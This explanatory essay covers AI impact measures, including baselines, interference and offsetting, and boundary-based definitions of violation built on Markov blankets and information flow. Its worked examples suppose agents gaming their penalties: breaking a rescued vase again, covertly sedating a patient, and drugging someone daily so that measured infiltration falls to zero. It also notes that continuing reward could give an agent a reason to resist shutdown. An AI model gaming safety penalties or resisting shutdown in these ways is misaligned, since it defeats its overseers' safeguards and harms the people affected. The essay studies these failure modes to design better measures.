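# Can a boundary violation be defined by causal influence alone, without a baseline?

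## What is a baseline, and why would anyone want to do without one?

In AI safety research, an impact measure discourages an artificial agent from changing the world more than its task requires. The further the world is from a second state, called the baseline, the more the measure subtracts from the agent's reward for the task. The baseline is how the world was before the agent arrived, or how it would have been without the agent's interference. Researchers have argued for years over which baseline to use, because each candidate encourages some kind of bad behaviour. A separate group of proposals starts from the boundary around a person and counts any influence that crosses it as a violation, unless the influence comes through the senses or the person consents to it. Such a definition appears to contain no baseline.

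The problem behind impact measures goes by the name of side effects. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, describe an agent that has to carry a box across a room without breaking the vases in its path. A designer can write a clause about vases into the reward, but then there is the lamp, and the cat, and whatever else the designer forgot. Nobody can finish such a list, so Krakovna and colleagues look for a single general penalty. At each step their agent receives

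$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1})$$

where $s_t$ is the state of the world at time $t$, $a_t$ is the agent's action and $r$ is the reward for the task. The baseline state is $s'$, the function $d$ measures how far the actual state lies from it, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that distance counts. The weight $\beta$ is there to let necessary damage through. A cooking agent has to break eggs to make an omelette, and the reward for the omelette should outweigh the penalty for the eggs, whereas the few seconds an agent saves by walking through a vase should not. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, write the same structure in different letters and note that it covers most proposals in the literature.

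The measure $d$ and the baseline $s'$ are separate choices. The measure that Krakovna and colleagues introduce, relative reachability, runs through every possible state $s$ and records how much harder that state has become to reach than it would be from the baseline:

$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\big)$$

Here $R(x;y)$ is close to 1 if the agent can get from $x$ to $y$ quickly and 0 if it cannot get there at all, and $|S|$ is the number of states. Breaking a hundred vases makes more states unreachable than breaking one, so the penalty is larger. Other measures could be used instead, such as how well the agent could still pursue a range of other goals, but the formula would still contain $s'$.

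In a later forum post, *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, Victoria Krakovna (posting as Vika, 2020) calls the baseline state a "reference point". "Reference" is useful as a broader term for anything a definition compares the actual case with, whether an action, a probability distribution, a mechanism or a rule. A baseline is one kind of reference, so a definition without a baseline could still depend on another kind.

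### Three baselines

The simplest choice is the starting-state baseline, $s'_t = s_0$, which is the state of the world when the agent began work. The inaction baseline, $s'_t = s_t^{(0)}$, is the state the world would have reached by time $t$ if the agent had done nothing from the beginning. The superscript gives the step from which the agent does nothing. The stepwise-inaction baseline, $s'_t = s_t^{(t-1)}$, is the state the world would have reached by time $t$ if the agent had taken all its actual actions except the last, and had done nothing at that step.

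Comparing worlds that diverged only one step ago can miss delayed effects. If the agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole in both worlds one step later, and by the time it hits the ground, the baseline already includes the falling vase. Users of the stepwise version therefore add inaction rollouts. They run both worlds forward with the agent idle and compare the futures, one with a smashed vase and one without.

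Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, describes two versions of a conveyor belt world that show how each baseline affects an agent's behaviour. In the first, a vase is moving towards the end of the belt, where it will fall and break, and the agent's task is to take it off. In the second, the object is a dish of sushi, a hungry customer sits at the end of the belt, and the agent's task doesn't involve the dish. The designer wants the agent to rescue the vase and leave the sushi alone.

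With the starting-state baseline the sushi goes wrong. The dish was whole at $s_0$, and once the customer has eaten it no action will bring it back, so the agent can keep its penalty down by snatching the dish from the belt. This is interference: the agent stops a change that it did not cause. The same would happen to the vase if the agent had been sent into the room for some other purpose, though there one might not mind. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, give interference a formal definition. Set the task reward to zero, so that only the impact term remains. An interference incentive exists if some policy $\pi$ then scores better than a default policy $\pi'$, such as doing nothing:

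$$W_{\pi}(s_0) > W_{\pi'}(s_0)$$

where $W$ is the expected discounted total of the impact term. The definition of the fault already contains a default course of action. Anyone who gives up baselines will need another way to say what interference is.

The inaction baseline gives the agent no reason to stop the customer from eating the sushi, since the customer would also eat it if the agent did nothing. But the vase would break if the agent did nothing, so an agent that rescues it keeps being penalized for the difference between a whole vase and a broken one. The agent can avoid further penalties by collecting its reward for the rescue, then putting the vase back on the belt and letting it break. Undoing its own useful result in this way is called offsetting.

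Some invented numbers show the incentive to break the vase after rescuing it. Suppose the agent gets 50 points once for the rescue, an episode lasts 20 steps, and the agent loses 3 points at every step at which the vase is whole in one world and broken in the other. In the idle world the vase breaks at step 5. An agent that lifts it off at step 1 and leaves it there is penalized from step 5 to step 20, so it loses 48 points over 16 steps and ends with 2. If it puts the vase back so that it breaks at step 8, it is penalized only at steps 5, 6 and 7, so it loses 9 points and ends with 41. Raising the penalty to 4 makes the problem worse, because rescuing the vase and leaving it safe now scores −14, below the 0 for doing nothing, while rescuing and then breaking it still scores 38.

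The stepwise baseline removes this incentive. With rollouts, the agent is penalized once for lifting the vase, because the vase's two futures differ. After that, a safe vase is the new default, so putting it back would bring a second penalty. The agent also has no reason to interfere with the sushi, since the customer eats it whether or not the agent idles for a step. Experiments in gridworlds, which are small worlds made of squares, support this.

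The stepwise baseline fails in other cases, though. Vika gives the example of an agent driving down a straight road. Once it accelerates, doing nothing means rolling forward at constant speed, through a red light and into a pedestrian. The rollout penalizes the agent for the collision at the moment it accelerates, whether or not it brakes later. After that, the collision is the default outcome, so hitting the pedestrian adds no further penalty, while braking probably would. The agent should offset its own earlier action, but the stepwise baseline discourages both good and bad offsetting.

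Lindner and colleagues distinguish good offsetting from bad by the purpose of the task. An agent that opens the front door to go shopping should close it again, because opening the door was only a means. An agent that rescues a vase should not undo the rescue, because the unbroken vase was the goal. No formula for $s'$ contains that distinction. Vika suggests returning to the inaction baseline and using the task reward to prevent bad offsetting, by rewarding the agent in every state in which the vase is still whole. Lindner and colleagues reply that many tasks have no distinct finished state to reward, that a reward high enough to prevent offsetting may also be high enough to make the agent ignore new side effects, and that an agent that keeps receiving reward after it has finished has a reason to resist being switched off. They conclude that the field needs a new baseline.

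### The trouble with "doing nothing"

Both inaction baselines also assume that we can define what doing nothing means for the agent. This is easy in a gridworld, because the programmer supplies an action with no effect. The inaction baseline that Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein proposed in 2017 is a world in which nobody ever switches the AI on. That is different from a world in which the AI is present but idle, since people may behave differently around it.

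The difficulty is worse when the agent is driving a car. On a winding road, doing nothing for a moment means a crash, and Krakovna and colleagues point out that the agent would then receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the coffee also spills in the baseline. Measuring from the start of the episode doesn't help if the agent took over from a human driver at speed. Weather and other chaotic systems cause a different problem, because almost any action eventually leads to a world unlike the one in which the agent did nothing. Lindner and colleagues expect that an agent penalized for such differences would either do nothing or, with a weaker penalty, fail to avoid real damage because the penalty doesn't separate it from the other changes. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) adds a practical objection that existing impact measures require an environment with observable states,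 which limits them to fairly simple settings.

Some of this trouble comes from using the baseline for two purposes. Lindner and colleagues want it to represent a safe policy. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) use it to represent what happens by default, however bad that may be, in order to filter out events that the agent did not cause. The second account fits the formula better, since the formula uses $s'$ only for subtraction. But the car example shows how much such a filter can let through, and the 2020 paper leaves the choice of default policy to future work.

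Baselines are a nuisance, but they may be unavoidable. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, hold that low impact is inherently comparative, since an action has low impact if it made little difference compared with what would otherwise have happened. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025), which uses the stepwise baseline, claims that good and bad in general are also inherently comparative. The most recent attempt, by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, uses two points of comparison. They first take the value of a world in which nobody deploys the agent, and argue that a catastrophe must at least fall below it. A robot that knocks over a vase also falls below it, so they add a second and usually far lower value, that of a course of events unrelated to human preferences, and measure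 how far the agent has moved the outcome from the first value towards the second.

All of these works try to measure how large or how bad a difference the agent has made, which requires a baseline. But some wrongs may not consist of such a difference. Someone who lets himself into a stranger's house, touches nothing and leaves has trespassed, although the house is just as it would have been. Or suppose an AI slips a sedative into a patient's drip, and a careless nurse would have given the same dose a minute later. By the time the nurse's dose would have taken effect, the patient's state hardly differs from the inaction baseline, yet most people would say that the AI had done something to the patient. Cases like these make it attractive to define a violation by the route the agent's influence takes, which requires some vocabulary from the study of causation.

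### Causal graphs and interventions

A causal graph is a set of variables joined by arrows, with no loops. An arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly influences the second. In an introduction for AI safety researchers, Hammond, Everitt and colleagues give the example of a sprinkler with an arrow to the greenness of the grass. Each variable that others point to has a mechanism, a rule that determines its value, or the probabilities of its values, from those other variables.

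This differs from ordinary statistics in its use of interventions, written $do(X = x)$. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard definition, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. An intervention replaces the mechanism of $X$ with the constant $x$ and leaves every other mechanism as it was. On the graph, this removes all arrows into $X$, which Gutmann (2025) describes as surgery in *Probabilistic Modelling and Reasoning Notes (Causality)*. For example, seeing green grass is evidence that the sprinkler has been running, unless someone painted the grass green, because painting it removes the arrow from the sprinkler to the grass's color.

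In this notation, the inaction baseline is the state of the world under $do$(every action so far = nothing), and the stepwise baseline is the state under $do$(last action = nothing). Both are counterfactuals, so computing them means keeping the background facts of the actual case, changing one thing by intervention and working out what follows. The starting state, by contrast, is a record of the past. Hammond and colleagues list harm and impact measures among the notions that depend on comparing outcomes across hypothetical worlds, so causal vocabulary does not by itself eliminate baselines. It does make them easy to spot, because somebody has to write a particular value inside the brackets of a $do$.

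A causal influence diagram is a causal graph that also marks which variables are an agent's decisions and which are its goals; the rest are facts about the world. Everitt and colleagues draw one for a system that recommends posts. The posts are the decision and the user's clicks are the goal. One arrow runs directly from posts to clicks, and another path runs through the user's opinion. They worry that the system may earn clicks by changing that opinion. Such diagrams are still used for newer systems: *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025) draws them for agents built on language models, such as one deciding whether to run a piece of code. But the posts diagram has no variable for the user's eyes, so a persuasive article and a chemical in the drinking water would both appear as an arrow from the decision to the opinion.

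Telling those two apart requires marking where a person begins, and the boundary proposals do this with another of Pearl's ideas, the Markov blanket. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that, once known, makes the inside and the outside statistically independent, so learning more about the outside tells you nothing more about the inside. *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket* quotes the philosopher Jakob Hohwy, who takes sensory input and active output together to form such a blanket around the mind. According to *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, the mathematician Andrew Critch similarly splits the boundary into a passive part, roughly perception, and an active part, roughly action.

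### A person, a message and a drug

A model with four variables, invented for the purpose, is enough to put the boundary idea to the test. An AI decides whether to give a person a drug. Call the decision $D$, with $D = 1$ for giving it and $D = 0$ for not. The decision can show up in a message that the person reads, and this message is the passive boundary, $P$. What she reads can change her interior, $V$, which covers her state of mind and the body that carries it. The drug can also change $V$ through the bloodstream, with no reading involved. Her interior then drives what she says and does, the active boundary, $A$. The arrows are

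$$D \to P \to V \to A \qquad \text{and} \qquad D \to V$$

The last arrow is the bypass, a causal path from the AI's action to the interior that does not go through the passive boundary. In a causal influence diagram, $D$ is the AI's decision and the other three variables are facts about the world. One can attach the AI's goal to whichever variable suits the example, such as $A$ if the AI benefits from what the person does next.

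Each variable after $D$ has a mechanism:

$$P = f_P(D, \varepsilon_P), \qquad V = f_V(P, D, \varepsilon_V), \qquad A = f_A(V, \varepsilon_A)$$

The $\varepsilon$ terms stand for everything the model leaves out, such as the person's mood that morning, and they are independent of one another and of $D$. If $f_V$ ignores its second argument, there is no bypass and $P$ screens the AI off from the interior, so anyone who knows what the message said learns nothing more about $V$ from knowing what the AI decided. If the drug works, $P$ no longer screens off the AI, because two people who read the same message will tend to differ in $V$ according to whether they received the drug.

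The independence of the $\varepsilon$ terms matters because without it, a purely statistical test could find a leak where there is none. For example, if the AI gives the drug only to people who are already agitated, $D$ and $V$ will be correlated even if the drug is a sugar pill and everyone gets the same message. The bypass is a claim about mechanisms, so one would test it by intervening to hold the message fixed, changing $D$, and seeing whether $V$ changes.

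The model also leaves out consent. A patient who has asked for an anaesthetic receives it along the same arrow as one who has not, so a full definition needs more than the four variables. But the proposals are mainly meant to capture the case without consent, and there they differ sharply from an impact measure. To apply an inaction baseline to the drug, somebody has to decide what counts as the AI doing nothing (no drug, no message, no AI in the building?) and then work out how the person would have fared in that world. Identifying the arrow from $D$ to $V$ seems to require neither step. The arrow exists if $V$ responds to $D$ under some fixed setting of the other variables, and nobody has to choose one value of $D$ as the normal one. If a violation is simply influence along the bypass, it depends on the route by which the AI reached the person, whatever would have happened to her otherwise,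 and perhaps no alternative world need be chosen.

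## How do the existing proposals define a violation?

Researchers have developed the boundary idea mostly in posts and comments on the forum LessWrong, and most of its mathematics comes from Critch. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022), Critch looks for one definition that fits a cell membrane, a fence around a yard and a national border. He hopes an AI could then respect the boundaries of individual people and of humanity as a whole. Chris Lakin's *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* uses Critch's measure of leakage to define a violation. A researcher who posts as davidad gives a different definition, in which an AI pierces a boundary by making a certain model of it less accurate.

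### Counting the information that leaks in

Critch begins with the whole world. Its state at time $t$ is $W_t$, and he means the complete state, with no detail left out. The states form a Markov chain, so the next state depends on the past only through the present one. He splits each state into four parts:

$$W_t = (V_t, A_t, P_t, E_t)$$

The world is divided into an interior, an active boundary, a passive boundary and an environment $E$, which is everything else. Together, the four parts must include everything in the world exactly once, but they need not be separate regions of space.

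$A$ and $P$ form a boundary because some arrows between one time step and the next are missing. No arrow runs from the environment to the interior or to the active boundary, and none runs from the interior to the environment or to the passive boundary. The environment can therefore affect the interior only by changing $P$ first, and the interior can affect the environment only by changing $A$ first. In the drug example, the AI and its decision belong to $E$. The message takes two steps to reach the person's interior, $E_t \to P_{t+1} \to V_{t+2}$, while the drug takes one, $E_t \to V_{t+1}$, along an arrow that the definition of a boundary excludes.

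Critch expects real organisms to fit this picture only roughly, so he measures how badly they fail to. His tool is conditional mutual information, which is the number of bits that one variable still reveals about another once a third is known:

$$I(X;Y \mid Z) = \sum_{x,y,z} p(x,y,z)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x,y \mid z)}{p(x \mid z)\,p(y \mid z)}$$

It is zero exactly when $X$ and $Y$ are independent given $Z$. Infiltration is then

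$$\mathrm{Infil}(\phi) = \mathrm{Agg}_{t \ge 0}\; I_\phi\big((V_{t+1}, A_{t+1});\, E_t \,\big|\, V_t, A_t, P_t\big)$$

where $\phi$ is a probability distribution over entire histories of the world and $\mathrm{Agg}$ is some way of combining the steps into one number. Suppose an observer already knows the person's interior, actions and perceptions at this moment. Infiltration is how much better she could predict the person's next interior and next action if she also knew the state of the environment. Exfiltration is the same quantity in the other direction:

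$$\mathrm{Exfil}(\phi) = \mathrm{Agg}_{t \ge 0}\; I_\phi\big((P_{t+1}, E_{t+1});\, V_t \,\big|\, A_t, P_t, E_t\big)$$

Mind-reading would be an example, since information would leave the interior without the person saying or doing anything. If both quantities are zero, the organism has a perfect information boundary. Critch calls the usual, leakier case an "approximate directed Markov blanket", directed because it has one channel for inward influence and another for outward influence.

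Suppose a vial is equally likely to contain a sedative or water, and the patient sees and hears the same things either way. She is drowsy at the next step nine times out of ten with the sedative and one time out of ten with water. Knowing what is in the vial then provides about 0.53 bits of information about her next state. If the sedative always made her drowsy and water never did, the value would be 1 bit. If the vial held either water or sugar solution, and neither had any effect, the value would be 0. The equal odds are part of $\phi$, and different odds would give a different value for the same sedative.

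The result also depends on $\mathrm{Agg}$, which Critch leaves open, mentioning an average, a discounted average and a maximum. If the vial is the only leak in a thousand steps, the maximum is still 0.53 bits but the average is about 0.0005 bits. The plain average is therefore unsuitable for detecting an assault, because a single assault barely raises the average over a long life.

Another open choice is the length of a time step. Critch writes that one could add a parameter for it later but that it isn't crucial, though it seems more important than that. If a step lasts a minute, a person can receive a message, read it and be upset by it within one step. Her perceptions at the start of the minute don't include the message, so the environment at that point helps to predict her state at the end, and ordinary reading counts as infiltration. If a step lasts a millisecond, the light from the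 page shows up in $P$ before it has any effect on $V$, so reading no longer counts as infiltration. In the published exchange *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (davidad and Lakin, 2024), davidad calls the single ticking clock in the present mathematics "clearly inadequate". He would prefer a partial order, which records which events can influence which others without assigning them all to numbered steps.

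Critch distinguishes infiltration of a boundary from violation of it. In his example, two paramecia open their membranes to exchange DNA. DNA crosses each boundary, but Critch doesn't call this a violation as long as each organism opened up in accordance with its own decision rule, his term for how its next interior and action follow from its present interior, action and perception. He gives a formula for infiltration, but explains how it differs from violation only through this example.

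### Lakin's shorter definition

Lakin's post, meant as a simpler account of Critch's, merges $A$ and $P$ into one boundary. For example, light from the environment activates the eyes, which are part of the boundary, and the eyes send signals to the brain, which is inside. The environment should not change the inside directly. From this he gets the definition "Boundary violations are infiltration across human Markov blankets."

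Lakin's definition is simpler than Critch's view but also broader, because it drops the distinction that the paramecia illustrated. Under it, even a patient who asks for an anaesthetic suffers a violation. To show what is missing, davidad gives a similar case in which a patient agrees to let a surgeon cut out a tumour, but an overzealous protector of boundaries stops the knife at the skin. He hopes that Critch's idea of boundary protocols, which are rules for opening a boundary by agreement, will eventually cover this, but says he doesn't yet see how to fill in the mathematics.

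Lakin also concedes that every human blanket leaks. Viruses in the air affect people in ways they cannot control, and brain waves spread into the surrounding fields. He answers that people work to reduce the leakage. A bacterium likewise takes things in through its gates and channels and resists anything that pierces its membrane. This is a fair description of organisms, but it leaves the definition without a threshold. If some infiltration is always going on, the definition either counts everyone as violated all the time or needs a limit on how many bits are acceptable.

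The one-line definition doesn't identify who is responsible for a violation either. The environment is roughly everything that is not the human, and Lakin notes that it isn't clear how to specify this in advance. A virus that an AI released and a virus that came from a bat produce the same number of bits. To hold an AI responsible, one has to separate its decision from the rest of $E$, as the four-variable model does with $D$, and then ask what that decision contributed.

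The main hypothesis in an earlier version of the post was that most, if not all, active harm from AI is a forceful violation of the causal separation between humans and their environment. Murder would violate the physical boundary, and taking control of someone's mind would violate the informational one. Lakin later removed the passage, saying that it was no longer necessary and described only one way to use boundaries.

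### A model that predicts worse than it should

davidad's interest is practical. In early 2024 his plan for AI safety, the Open Agency Architecture, had about £50 million of British government money behind it for three years. From boundaries he wants a formal version of certain injunctions: against doing harm, against disrespecting autonomy and, most ambitiously, against excluding humans from cooperation. He credits the mathematics to Critch, but when other forum users asked him which everyday acts would count as piercing a boundary, he gave a definition that differs from Critch's.

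He treats a boundary as dividing up a causal model, which is itself an abstraction from a more detailed physical model. To pierce the boundary is to counterfactually "cause the abstract model that represents the boundary to increase in prediction error". He measures the error against the best model that uses the same variables but allows any arrows across the boundary.

Some notation, which is not davidad's, helps to separate the comparisons. Let $M$ be the abstract model, in which nothing crosses the boundary except through the proper channels. Let $M^{+}$ be the best model with the same variables and no such restriction, and let $L$ be the prediction error of a model. The quantity of interest is the gap

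$$G = L(M) - L(M^{+})$$

An action pierces the boundary if $G$ is larger than it would have been without that action. Subtracting $L(M^{+})$ makes sense because people are hard to predict even when nobody pierces their boundary. If someone flips a coin to decide where to have lunch, both models predict the choice badly, so $G$ doesn't grow and nobody has pierced the boundary.

The gap is closely related to infiltration. Suppose both models predict the person's next interior and action, and that the error is the average surprise in bits, which is a standard choice. Then

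$$G = I\big((V_{t+1}, A_{t+1});\, E_t \mid V_t, A_t, P_t\big) + D$$

The first term is Critch's infiltration at one step, computed on davidad's abstract variables. The second, $D$, is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities of the person's next state, given only $V_t$, $A_t$ and $P_t$, and the probabilities that $M$ assigns. It measures how much worse $M$ predicts than the best model without forbidden arrows. If one always refitted $M$ as well as possible, $D$ would be zero and the gap $G$ would equal infiltration. But davidad's examples refer to how people typically perceive and act, which suggests that $M$ is a fixed model of normal human functioning. $G$ can then rise without any infiltration if a person starts to respond to her perceptions in a way that $M$ does not predict.

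The word "counterfactually" in davidad's sentence adds a comparison that infiltration lacks. An action increases the error only if the error is higher than it would have been otherwise, and the sentence doesn't specify what the AI would otherwise have done. In the vial example, Critch's formula gives one number for a world in which the sedative and the water are equally likely. But to decide whether a particular injection is a violation under davidad's definition, one has to compare the gap after that injection with the gap after something else.

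### Bits and preferences

Critch builds on information rather than preferences because others can learn a person's preferences only indirectly, through her behaviour, whereas he thinks outside observers can often detect a boundary by counting bits of mutual information between variables. He therefore calls boundaries more objective than preferences, or at least "intersubjectively verifiable". He expects this to matter for bargaining, because parties with very different wants might still agree on a rule if they can state it in terms not specific to either of them, such as mutual information and Pearl's notion of causation. He also suspects that colonies of living systems tend to arrive at protocols for respecting boundaries, though he labels this speculation.

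One reader objected that preferences are as much a part of the world as anything else, and that a program with public source code has its preferences on display. This is true of programs but doesn't help much with people, whose preferences are harder to find than their physical boundaries. The more serious difficulty is estimation. *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray–Scott Spots?* (2026) uses conditional mutual information on a far simpler subject, simulated spots of two reacting chemicals that grow and divide. It tests whether the flow of the chemicals across the edge of a spot screens off its inside from its outside. Such estimates get much worse as the number of dimensions grows, and a person has more dimensions than a spot. Even for the spots, the method could not be run on the full chemical fields, so the test uses summaries of the inside and the outside.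 With the regions held fixed, a leak that appears in the summaries is real, but a summary can miss a leak.

The number of bits that flow in can also be infinite. If the interior copied a real number from the environment exactly, it would take in infinitely many digits. *The problem of infinite information flow* (2025) proposes dividing continuous variables into discrete cells in such cases, because a larger flow can't be distinguished from a smaller one if both measure as infinite. This fix seems reasonable, but observers who choose different cells may count different numbers of bits.

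So the claim of objectivity is best read as relative to a choice of variables, distribution and estimation method. Two observers who agree on these should get the same answer without asking the person anything, which isn't true of most attempts to infer what somebody wants.

None of the three writers claims that his definition needs no baseline. Critch comes closest. He lists impact regularization, the problem that baselines were meant to solve, among eight problems he thinks boundaries would help with, and in a follow-up he suggests that having too much impact will often mean violating the boundaries of something that lives or supports life. He contrasts boundaries with preferences rather than with baselines, though a reader could easily conclude that he has removed the baseline, since his formula mentions no idle agent or starting state. Lakin adopts the formula without discussing whether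 it needs a baseline. davidad's definition makes two explicit comparisons, one between two models and the other between what happened and what would have happened.

### A creature that moves

The best-known objection to these proposals concerns the Markov blanket itself. Abram Demski (2023), in *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets*, attributes it to Sam Eisenstat. In this objection, the physical world is a causal graph with a node for each small region of space at each moment, and a Markov blanket is a fixed set of those nodes. For a creature that sits still or drifts at a known speed, the set is easy to draw as a kind of tube through space and time.

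But a grasshopper may jump left or right depending on what it sees. A tube that follows the left path is empty whenever the grasshopper goes right, and a tube that covers both paths always includes grass as well as the grasshopper. No fixed set of nodes contains the whole grasshopper and nothing else. Nearly everything we would want to call an agent responds to its surroundings in this way, so if the objection works, the definition fails.

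Waiting to see which way the grasshopper jumps doesn't help. A blanket is defined by probabilities, and once every value is known, all the variables are trivially independent, so any set of nodes would count as a blanket. One could instead build a graph in which the grasshopper has its own node wherever it goes. Demski replies that anyone who can build such a graph has already found the agent and doesn't need a blanket to identify it.

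Lakin summarized Demski's objection as an imagined conversation in *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski*, and Demski corrected a draft. In the summary, Demski knows of no other framework that would work, but sees no fundamental reason why one couldn't exist. Lakin adds that three other alignment researchers told him they didn't understand the criticism and strongly disagreed with it.

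John Wentworth, another researcher on the forum, pointed out that the argument wrongly assumes the blanket must be a set of nodes that cuts the graph in two. In general, a blanket can be any random variable that makes the inside and the outside independent, including one computed from the physical state in a complicated way. The temperature of the grasshopper's surface, wherever that surface is, is a valid variable. Demski accepted this and added a note to his post saying he had wrongly assumed that the blanket would have to relate nicely to a causal model. Lakin then moved the criticism out of his own post.

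In the comments, Demski points out a problem with the retraction. If the blanket no longer comes from a causal graph, it doesn't automatically have causal properties, and Critch needs those to speak of input and output. The bypass in the four-variable model illustrates the problem. Testing for it requires holding $P$ fixed by intervention, which is clear enough if $P$ is a message. But if $P$ is the temperature of a moving surface, countless arrangements of the atoms would give the surface the same temperature, and they may affect the interior differently. So $do(P = p)$ has no definite meaning until someone chooses among these arrangements.

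One suggestion in the same discussion is to build a high-level causal model on top of the physical one, with a map that sends low-level interventions to matching high-level ones. This might well work, and it resembles what davidad means by an abstraction. The objection therefore no longer shows that moving creatures lack blankets, though it still shows that a purely statistical blanket isn't enough for a definition that is supposed to rest on causal influence.

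### Finding blankets in data

An AI must locate people's boundaries before it can respect them. Lakin suggests using causal discovery, which infers from data and experiments which causal arrows exist. He remembers a researcher in the field answering roughly "yeah possibly" when he asked whether this could find agents in the real world.

Beck and Ramstead (2025) go further for simple systems. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* gives an algorithm that watches many small elements and labels each as interior, boundary or environment. The labels can change from moment to moment, so the algorithm can follow an object that moves or exchanges matter with its surroundings, which is the case that troubled Demski. They report that it correctly labels the parts of Newton's cradle, a burning fuse, a simulated cell and the Lorenz attractor, a standard example of chaos.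 *Unsupervised Agent Discovery* (2025), a forum post, proposes to handle movement by looking for features that stay the same as the agent travels, perhaps with Slot Attention, a machine-learning method that picks out objects.

None of this identifies people, since even a fuse has a blanket. Beck and Ramstead caution that a blanket indicates only a possible way of dividing a system in two "and nothing else". An older dispute concerns whether blankets exist in the world at all. The neuroscientist Karl Friston made them central to his theory of living systems, but Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues object in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* that his followers confuse a tool for drawing inferences with a physical edge between an agent and the world. Even a perfect detector would find many blankets, and someone would still have to decide which ones deserve protection.

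### The variables come first

All three definitions take the choice of variables as given. Critch needs the split into $V$, $A$, $P$ and $E$ before he can define infiltration, Lakin needs to know what counts as the human, and davidad holds the variables fixed while he compares models with different arrows.

Scott Garrabrant, whose work on agents and their environments Critch cites, raised part of this in a comment on *«Boundaries», Part 3a*. He thought the division of the boundary into active and passive parts was wrong, because some features would seem to be controlled by both sides or by neither. Critch replied that the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors, could be used to assign each feature to $A$ if the interior has more control over it and to $P$ if the environment has more. Garrabrant accepted that this divides the features cleanly by definition,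 but doubted that the categories were natural ones.

The skin is a harder case than either of them discussed. Lakin counts it as part of the boundary, and by Critch's test much of it belongs in $P$, since the environment controls what presses on it or pricks it. Suppose $P$ contains the complete state of the skin. Physical influences travel at a finite speed, so if the time steps are short enough, nothing outside can reach the interior without altering the skin first. When a needle is halfway through the skin, the needle and the sedative inside it are part of the skin's state at that moment. Once $P_t$ describes all this, the environment adds nothing to the prediction of $V_{t+1}$, so infiltration is zero. The secret injection, which was supposed to be the clearest violation, therefore counts as an influence that entered properly, through $P$.

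If $P$ contains only the eyes, ears and other sense organs, and the rest of the skin counts as interior, the same needle causes infiltration as soon as it touches her. The physics is the same in both descriptions. The second gives the desired answer, but because whoever chose the variables had already classed sight, but not injection, as a legitimate input.

davidad's version avoids the first result if the abstract $P$ contains sensations and leaves out needles. Critch can't use that remedy as his definition stands, since his four parts must describe literally everything, though he mentions compressed versions as a subject for later work. But leaving things out is also a choice, and davidad doesn't expect an AI to make it alone. His main plan is for people to take part in building the AI's model of the world, with the identification of things that have boundaries perhaps added as a layer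 of interpretation on top.

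## Does measuring information flow remove the reference?

Even if everyone agrees on which features of the world make up a person's interior and which make up her senses, infiltration still depends on the distribution $\phi$ over histories of the world, and therefore on how often the AI acts one way rather than another. The definition in *«Boundaries», Part 3a* works with "any given distribution over world histories", so someone has to supply that distribution.

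### An AI that always gives the drug

An invented version of the drug example shows how much depends on this. Keep the message the same in every case, and let the drug fix the person's state completely, so that $V = D$. She is sedated on the days when the AI gives her the drug and awake on the others. No bypass could be stronger. Since $V$ is a copy of $D$, the mutual information between them is just the uncertainty about $D$. If the AI gives the drug with probability $q$, then

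$$I(V;D) = -q\log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

An AI that drugs her on half of all days scores 1 bit. One that drugs her one day in ten scores 0.469 bits, and one that drugs her every day scores 0.

Information flow, measured in bits, is how much an observer could learn. If an AI drugs a person every day, an observer who already knows this learns nothing from hearing that it did so today, and can't predict the person's state any better. The measure therefore counts complete and permanent control over someone's mind as zero infiltration.

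In practice, there is always some variation. If the syringe jams on one day in a thousand, for example, the score is still only about 0.011 bits, far less than for an AI that drugs her occasionally.

The formula also gives the same value for $q$ and $1-q$. Drugging her nine days in ten scores 0.469 bits, the same as drugging her one day in ten, although she spends nine times as many days sedated. Suppose the designers penalize infiltration and the AI currently drugs her every other day. It can reduce the penalty to zero either by stopping or by drugging her every day, and it will prefer the second if it gains anything from having her sedated.

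### Where could the distribution come from?

A researcher who posts on LessWrong as Dalcy noticed the same dependence in Lenia, an artificial world in which smooth patterns glide about. A glider seems to have a boundary because we imagine it meeting various hazards, such as bullets, and staying mostly intact. But suppose $\phi$ contains only worlds in which a single glider drifts through empty space. So little happens in these worlds that Dalcy suspects many other ways of dividing them up would also show low infiltration and count as boundaries by accident. Adding worlds with bullets and other patterns to $\phi$ would probably exclude these accidental boundaries, but somebody has to decide which hazards to add, and Dalcy finds that decision subjective.

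The two examples fail for the same reason. In the empty world nothing tests the boundary, and when the AI always gives the drug, nothing varies in a way that would reveal the breach.

Dalcy proposes that $\phi$ should follow from the stable mechanisms in the world. If a gun fires in random directions, histories in which the glider dodges a bullet belong in $\phi$, because something in the world produces them. A history that begins from conditions so finely tuned that everything decays into noise doesn't belong, because no mechanism would bring those conditions about. One should therefore use a causal model of the mechanisms to decide which interventions to try on the boundary. For the interventions, Dalcy points to a method that *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) introduced.

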